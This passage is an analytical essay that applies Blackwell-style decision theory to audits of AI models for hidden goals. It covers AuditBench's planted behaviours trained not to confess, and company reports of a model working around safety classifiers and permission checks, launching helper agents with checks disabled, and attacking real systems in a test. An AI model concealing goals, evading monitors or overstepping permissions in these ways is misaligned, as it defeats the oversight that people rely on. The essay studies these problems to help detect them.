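After either result, the worst table gives a probability of 47%, so an evaluator who prepares for the worst after seeing the result always restricts the system and gets 0.5. Deploying whatever the result would have given 0.8. An evaluator who chooses a complete plan before the test avoids this loss, because one available plan is to ignore the result and deploy, which guarantees 0.8 under both tables.

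Evaluators willing to assign probabilities to the tables can return to Bayes' rule by splitting a state. "State 2 and recognises the test" and "state 2 and doesn't" become separate states with their own rows, and the theory applies as before. Averaging the two rows works only for a single run. A system that recognises one test probably recognises the next, and using the averaged row over repeated runs would treat those runs as independent.

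### Comparing tests without a prior

Sometimes evaluators trust the table but not the prior. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025), a paper in economic theory, considers a decision maker who knows the test's table and the exact long-run frequency of each result, but doesn't know how common each state is. For example, a developer might test a great many systems that were trained the same way but have different goals, then decide what to do with the next one. The decision maker considers every distribution of states that would produce the observed frequencies and picks the action whose worst expected payoff across those distributions is highest.

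If q lists the shares of the three goals, the frequencies of the results are the product qF. Two distributions q and r produce the same frequencies exactly when (q − r)F = 0. The vectors d for which dF = 0 form F's null space, and they are the changes in the mixture of goals that the test can't detect. Test F is at least as good as test G for all such decisions exactly when every vector in F's null space is also in G's.

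If F misses nothing that G detects, the distributions that remain possible after F are a subset of those that remain possible after G, so the worst case cannot get worse. Conversely, suppose G detects a change that F misses. Then some distribution remains possible after F that G would have ruled out. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is an action with a low payoff under that distribution and a higher payoff under every distribution that remains possible after G. If the user can also choose a safe action with a payoff in between, the user of G does better.

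| Test (constructed example and Liu's P and Q) | Undetectable change in the shares of states 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Full record | None |
| Alarm summary | (0, 1, −1) |
| Alarm summary when only state 2 responds | (1, 0, −1) |
| P | (2, −1, −1) |
| Q | (10, −7, −3) |

The full record is at least as good as each of the other tests. If the true shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a developer with the record learns them exactly and can choose the repair for state 1, for an expected payoff of 1. A developer with only the alarm summary learns just that a third of the systems have the intended goal, and then no choice in the repair decision guarantees more than 2/3. No two of the other four tests are comparable, since each misses a different change, but P and Q together detect every change.

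Every ranking by garbling is also a ranking by null space, because if G = FM, then dF = 0 implies dG = 0. The new order ranks more pairs because it ignores how noisy a test is. It rates Blackwell's strong test, with positive rates of (0, 1/2, 1), and his feeble one, with (0.49, 0.50, 0.51), as equally good, since both miss only changes in the direction (1, −2, 1). With exact frequencies, a difference of one percentage point is as detectable as a difference of fifty. Evaluators with a few hundred runs shouldn't treat those two tests as equals. For them, the null space is more useful for finding which questions a test can never answer than for ranking tests.

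### Distrusting the result instead of the table

An evaluator who is uneasy about a test might react less to it than Bayes' rule requires, and this can make better evidence harmful. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 1/3 probability that a system has the intended goal and moves only halfway from there to the correct posterior. The payoff is 1 for deploying a good system or restricting a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. A short report that should raise the probability to 70% takes this evaluator to about 52%, so they deploy and are right 70% of the time. A fuller report splits the same cases equally into ones that should be at 60% and ones that should be at 80%. The evaluator moves to about 47% and 57%, so they restrict the first group, deploy the second, and are right only 60% of the time.

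A cap on confidence is safer when there are only two states. Suppose the evaluator updates correctly but never lets the probability of the intended goal go above 75%. Above the cap, they keep taking the action that is best at 75%, so their expected payoff is a straight line in the true probability. This line continues the curve of best achievable payoffs without bending it downwards, so the payoff stays convex and more evidence never lowers it on average. In the example, this evaluator deploys in both groups and is right 70% of the time.

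With three or more goals, this kind of caution is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* shows that no continuous rule between Bayes' rule and ignoring the evidence is safe in that case. An evaluator who suspects that a harmful system would pass the test therefore does better to raise the probability of a quiet result from a harmful system in the table, and then update in full.

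## What published audits of AI goals are sufficient for

To apply this to a real system, evaluators need to estimate how often a system with a harmful goal would pass their tests. Researchers can estimate this by training a hidden goal into a model and asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it. AI companies also publish long audit reports on their own models, whose goals nobody knows for certain. Both kinds of audit provide good support for some decisions but very little for others.

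### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective, then trained it not to reveal that objective when questioned. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

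Information that a model has learned to keep out of its replies may appear in other text it writes. In one technique from the 2025 paper, auditors arrange the text so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, they drop the chat format and let the model continue raw text.

Three successes in four attempts is a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result concerns a single planted goal. This is enough to show that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, and to decide whether auditing deserves more research. Someone deciding whether to trust an audit that found no hidden goal in a different model would also need to know how often auditors miss other goals, and how often they report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

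### What extra access guarantees

Some auditors can only chat with a model, while others also have its weights or its training data. A team with the weights can run the model itself, so it can follow any plan open to a chat-only team and ignore everything else. This holds even when the plan chooses each question based on earlier answers. The chat team's evidence is therefore a garbling of what the other team could collect, so with the best use of the evidence, more access is at least as good for every decision. The argument does not rank a team with only the weights against a team with a chat window and the training data, because neither can reproduce the other's evidence.

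A contest between human teams is much weaker evidence about whether access matters, because teams also differ in skill and luck. If one of four teams fails, there is a one-in-four chance that it is the team with the least access, even if access makes no difference. Organisers also can't rerun the game with people who have learned the answer, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't show how much the extra access helps or whether real auditors will use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues study these questions by replacing human auditors with an AI agent that starts each audit afresh.

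### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One behaviour is steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model, and another is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to stop the models confessing. One trains a model to imitate evasive answers, and the other, called KTO, also penalises confessions. Combining every behaviour with each type of training data and each method against confessing gives 56 models.

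The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a separate AI classifier judged at least one guess to be right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
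|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. With the scaffolded tools, another AI writes a varied batch of inputs for the agent. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

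Petri and honesty steering gave the agent more access but made it less successful. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the agent could have ignored the tool and didn't. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and in half of these runs they pursued ideas from the summaries. The summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without.

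The scaffolded tools, by contrast, gave auditors little information they could not already get. An auditor with plain prefilling could have written the same varied inputs, given enough time. Agents with the plain text-completion tool did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. Most of the improvement of around 20 percentage points therefore seems to come from better use of the same access.

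How the researchers trained a model mattered even more than which tools the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO, where no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

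These results are useful for choosing a tool to search for flaws if each guess is easy to check. Scaffolded text completion is the sensible first choice, but which tool is used hardly matters if the model resembles the hardest group.

### Why a detection rate can't settle deployment

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so all these figures are detection rates. A deployment decision also depends on how often the audit would flag a model that has the intended goal.

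The published success rate isn't quite a row in a probability table either, because the classifier that scores each run knows the right answer. A developer auditing a new model gets only the ten guesses, and the agent would presumably make ten guesses about a harmless model too. Someone has to investigate the guesses and decide whether they justify an alarm. Suppose that this process raises an alarm with probability d if the goal is harmful and f if it is the intended one. In the constructed deploy-or-restrict decision with equal priors, deploying after a clean result and restricting after an alarm has an expected payoff of

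(1/3) × 2(1 − f) + (2/3) × d = (2/3)(1 + d − f)

The value is 2/3 with no audit and 4/3 with certainty. The audit therefore provides a share d − f of what certainty would add, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. For the constructed alarm test, this share is 0.7 − 0.1, or 60%. Without f, we can say only that an audit with a detection rate of 58% provides between 0%, if false alarms are as common as detections, and 58%, if there are no false alarms.

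False alarms could even change the ranking of the tools. Scaffolded text completion's detection rate is 22.5 points higher than ordinary chat's, but if its false-alarm rate were also more than 22.5 points higher, ordinary chat would be better for this decision. This is a concern because Sheshadri and colleagues found that honesty steering often produces false admissions of misalignment, which send the agent after false leads.

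A detection rate alone can still show that an audit is inadequate, because it limits how much a clean result can raise the odds of the intended goal. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, a clean result multiplies those odds by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is at most 1/(1 − d). The following table starts from a probability of 1/3 and generously assumes that the follow-up investigation confirms every correct guess and rejects every wrong one.

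| Audit | Detection rate | Probability of the intended goal after a clean result, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 39% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 44% |
| Scaffolded text completion, all models | 58.0% | 54% |
| Scaffolded text completion, easiest group | 86.6% | 79% |

If deploying a harmful system has a payoff of −10, deployment requires a probability of about 85% that the system has the intended goal, and none of these audits raises the probability that high. A single clean audit would need a detection rate of at least 10/11, or about 91%. If the developer already puts the probability of the intended goal at 80%, an audit with no false alarms would need a detection rate of only 27%. Ordinary chat would meet that requirement on average, but the audits of the hardest group would not.

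Detection rates also depend on what auditors suspect beforehand. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would include the right one 71% of the time without looking at the model, a higher rate than any tool in the benchmark achieved. The agent had no such list, and neither does anyone who audits a new model for unknown goals.

### What a system card supports

AI companies offer their own audits as evidence for releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) accompanied a decision to release one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low rather than very low".

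Fable 5.1 has the same weights with or without its cyber safeguards, so evidence about its goal in one form is largely evidence about its goal in the other. The payoffs differ because a system with a harmful goal could do more damage with fewer restrictions. The same posterior might therefore justify releasing Fable 5.1 to the public with the safeguards but not removing them.

Anthropic's automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, and less than in Mythos 5. This is reasonable evidence for replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which only requires comparing the two models. It is weaker evidence for releasing Mythos 5.1 at all, because both Mythos models could be too misaligned to release.

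Monitoring of internal use also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The monitors found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious acts or long-running deception.

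A developer deciding whether to repair the permission checks doesn't need to know whether overeagerness or a hidden goal explains these cases, because the repair is worthwhile either way. The explanation matters much more to someone deciding whether to give the model unsupervised control of sensitive systems. For that decision, the strength of the finding that there was no deception depends on the share of deceptive acts the monitors catch. If that share is m and the monitors find no deception in n independent completions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of deceptive acts is about 3/(nm). If a perfect monitor finds none in ten million completions, the bound is about one in 3.3 million. If the monitor catches only 1% of such acts, the bound is about one in 33,000.

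Nobody knows m for a model that conceals its goal well, and m may be falling. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### How a risk report combines its evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the argument behind the "low" rating as a series of numbered claims. One of them is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Four further claims support it:

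- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training processes used for these particular models produced it.
- It is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

None of the four arguments is strong enough alone to support the conclusion, so the case depends on combining them. As a made-up example, suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 1, the two stronger arguments each divide them by 3, and the two weaker ones each divide them by 2. If the four are independent given the model's goal, the odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability below 3%. But if all four would look the same whenever a model hides its goal well, together they are no better than one of the stronger arguments, and the probability is 25%.

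The truth is probably between these extremes. Hubinger asked for evidence from outside the tests, and the two claims about training are evidence of that kind, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason as the alignment assessment. Experience with earlier models is less independent, because it presumably rests partly on similar assessments of those models.

The rating also depends on safeguards. Anthropic claims that if a model did have unknown pervasive misalignment, it is "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of such misalignment is 5% and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 60% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then at most 2% with the safeguards and up to 5% without them. Evidence that justifies releasing a model under monitoring may therefore not justify reducing the monitoring. It may not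 justify releasing the next model either, because capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

### From "very low" to "low"

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the executive summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic lowered its confidence, and the rating has been "low" since the August risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the "low" rating.

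The incidents changed the rating, but Anthropic kept releasing new models. The incidents had more effect on how evaluators run tests. Anthropic notes that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so its audits had already found the relevant dispositions. That was arguably enough evidence to decide, without knowing the models' ultimate goals, to keep them off the open internet when their cyber safeguards were disabled.

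Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a similar split release in November, with Fable for all users and Mythos by application. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the misalignment rating remained "low" and tentatively agrees with it, but he complains that marginal assessments in Anthropic's risk categories are "ultimately a function of vibes". "Low" is also a poor summary for readers whose payoffs differ from Anthropic's. If "low" could mean either 1% or 5%, a regulator whose threshold is 3% can't tell whether to object.

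Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in the 43% of audit transcripts that cheema discusses, which further complicates the evidence for the 5.2 models. If an auditor discarded those transcripts, and the rest were unaffected by this awareness and independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be only about 1.75 times as high. But the scenarios that most tempt a model to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, in which case discarding them would leave little evidence about the situations that matter most.

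### Turning internal activity into text

Auditors have more reason to look at a model's activations if its outputs are becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

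For Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. The tool, a natural language autoencoder, is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

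This resembles a test of sufficiency. If the second copy could always recover the activation exactly, by a method that did not depend on the model's goal, the description would keep all the information in the activation and be just as good for any decision. But a human reader might still misunderstand it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or easy to read, so choices of wording that mean nothing to a person could carry some of the information. The method might also depend on the goal, since both copies start out as the model the auditors are investigating.

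Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases, supported by other methods, where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data. The case studies show that the tool can find something real in a production model, but not how often it misses things or reports beliefs that aren't there.

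A tool can be too unreliable to use alone and still be worth adding to another test. In a constructed example, a tool that reads activations catches 30% of harmful systems and raises false alarms about 2% of good ones. With equal priors, it provides 28% of what certainty would add to the deploy-or-restrict decision, compared with 60% for the alarm test. If the two are independent given the goal and the developer restricts the system after an alarm from either, together they provide 67%. If models get better at hiding misconduct and the alarm test catches only 40% of harmful systems, it provides 30% alone and 46% with the tool, so the tool adds more than twice as much as before. These gains depend on the tool catching harmful systems that the alarm test misses.

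### Whether results for planted goals transfer

The main objection to audits of planted goals is that goals which arise by accident in training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues raise it themselves. They trained each model on a narrow set of examples, and earlier research by Minder and colleagues found that such training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A goal that emerged gradually from long and varied training might leave more diffuse traces. If so, the audits would give good estimates for the probability table's row on planted goals but not for the row on natural goals, which the developer needs.

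If planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, the detection rate for planted goals is an upper limit on the rate for natural ones. Auditors who miss half of the planted goals would then probably miss at least half of the natural ones, so a poor benchmark result would be a good reason not to rely on the audit. But it is uncertain whether planted goals are easier to find. Researchers trained the AuditBench models specifically not to confess, whereas a model whose goal arose by accident might answer honestly when asked about it.

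Another reply is to vary how researchers plant the goals and see how much the results change. Sheshadri and colleagues did this, and recommend staying uncertain about which training methods best represent future models. That uncertainty makes repeated audits less convincing. In a constructed example, suppose natural goals are equally likely to resemble an easy group, with a detection rate of 87%, or a hard group, with a rate of 22%. Suppose also that there are no false alarms and that the prior probability of the intended goal is 1/3. After four clean audits, the probability of the intended goal is 73%, because a harmful goal that has survived four audits is probably in the hard group. An evaluator who simply averages the two detection rates would put the probability at 92% and, if deploying a harmful system has a payoff of −10, would wrongly deploy. Reaching the threshold for deployment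 would take seven clean audits, or more if the audits tend to miss the same goals.

AuditBench's results suggest that the ranking of tools, like their detection rates, may not transfer to natural goals. On models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, tools that inspect or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with KTO training, the same tools lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. If the ranking changes between two ways of planting the same behaviour, it could easily change again for natural goals.

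Audits of production models avoid the problem of transfer, because whatever they find arose in ordinary training. Examples include the hidden test awareness in Opus 4.6 and the dispositions that Anthropic described before the summer's incidents. These audits lack a count of the problems they missed.

Auditors could estimate that count by having two teams examine the same model separately, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one team finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's eight, which suggests that it finds about half of all problems and that there are about 20 in total. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. A goal that the model conceals well would violate the second assumption. Both teams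 would probably miss it, so the estimate would be too low.
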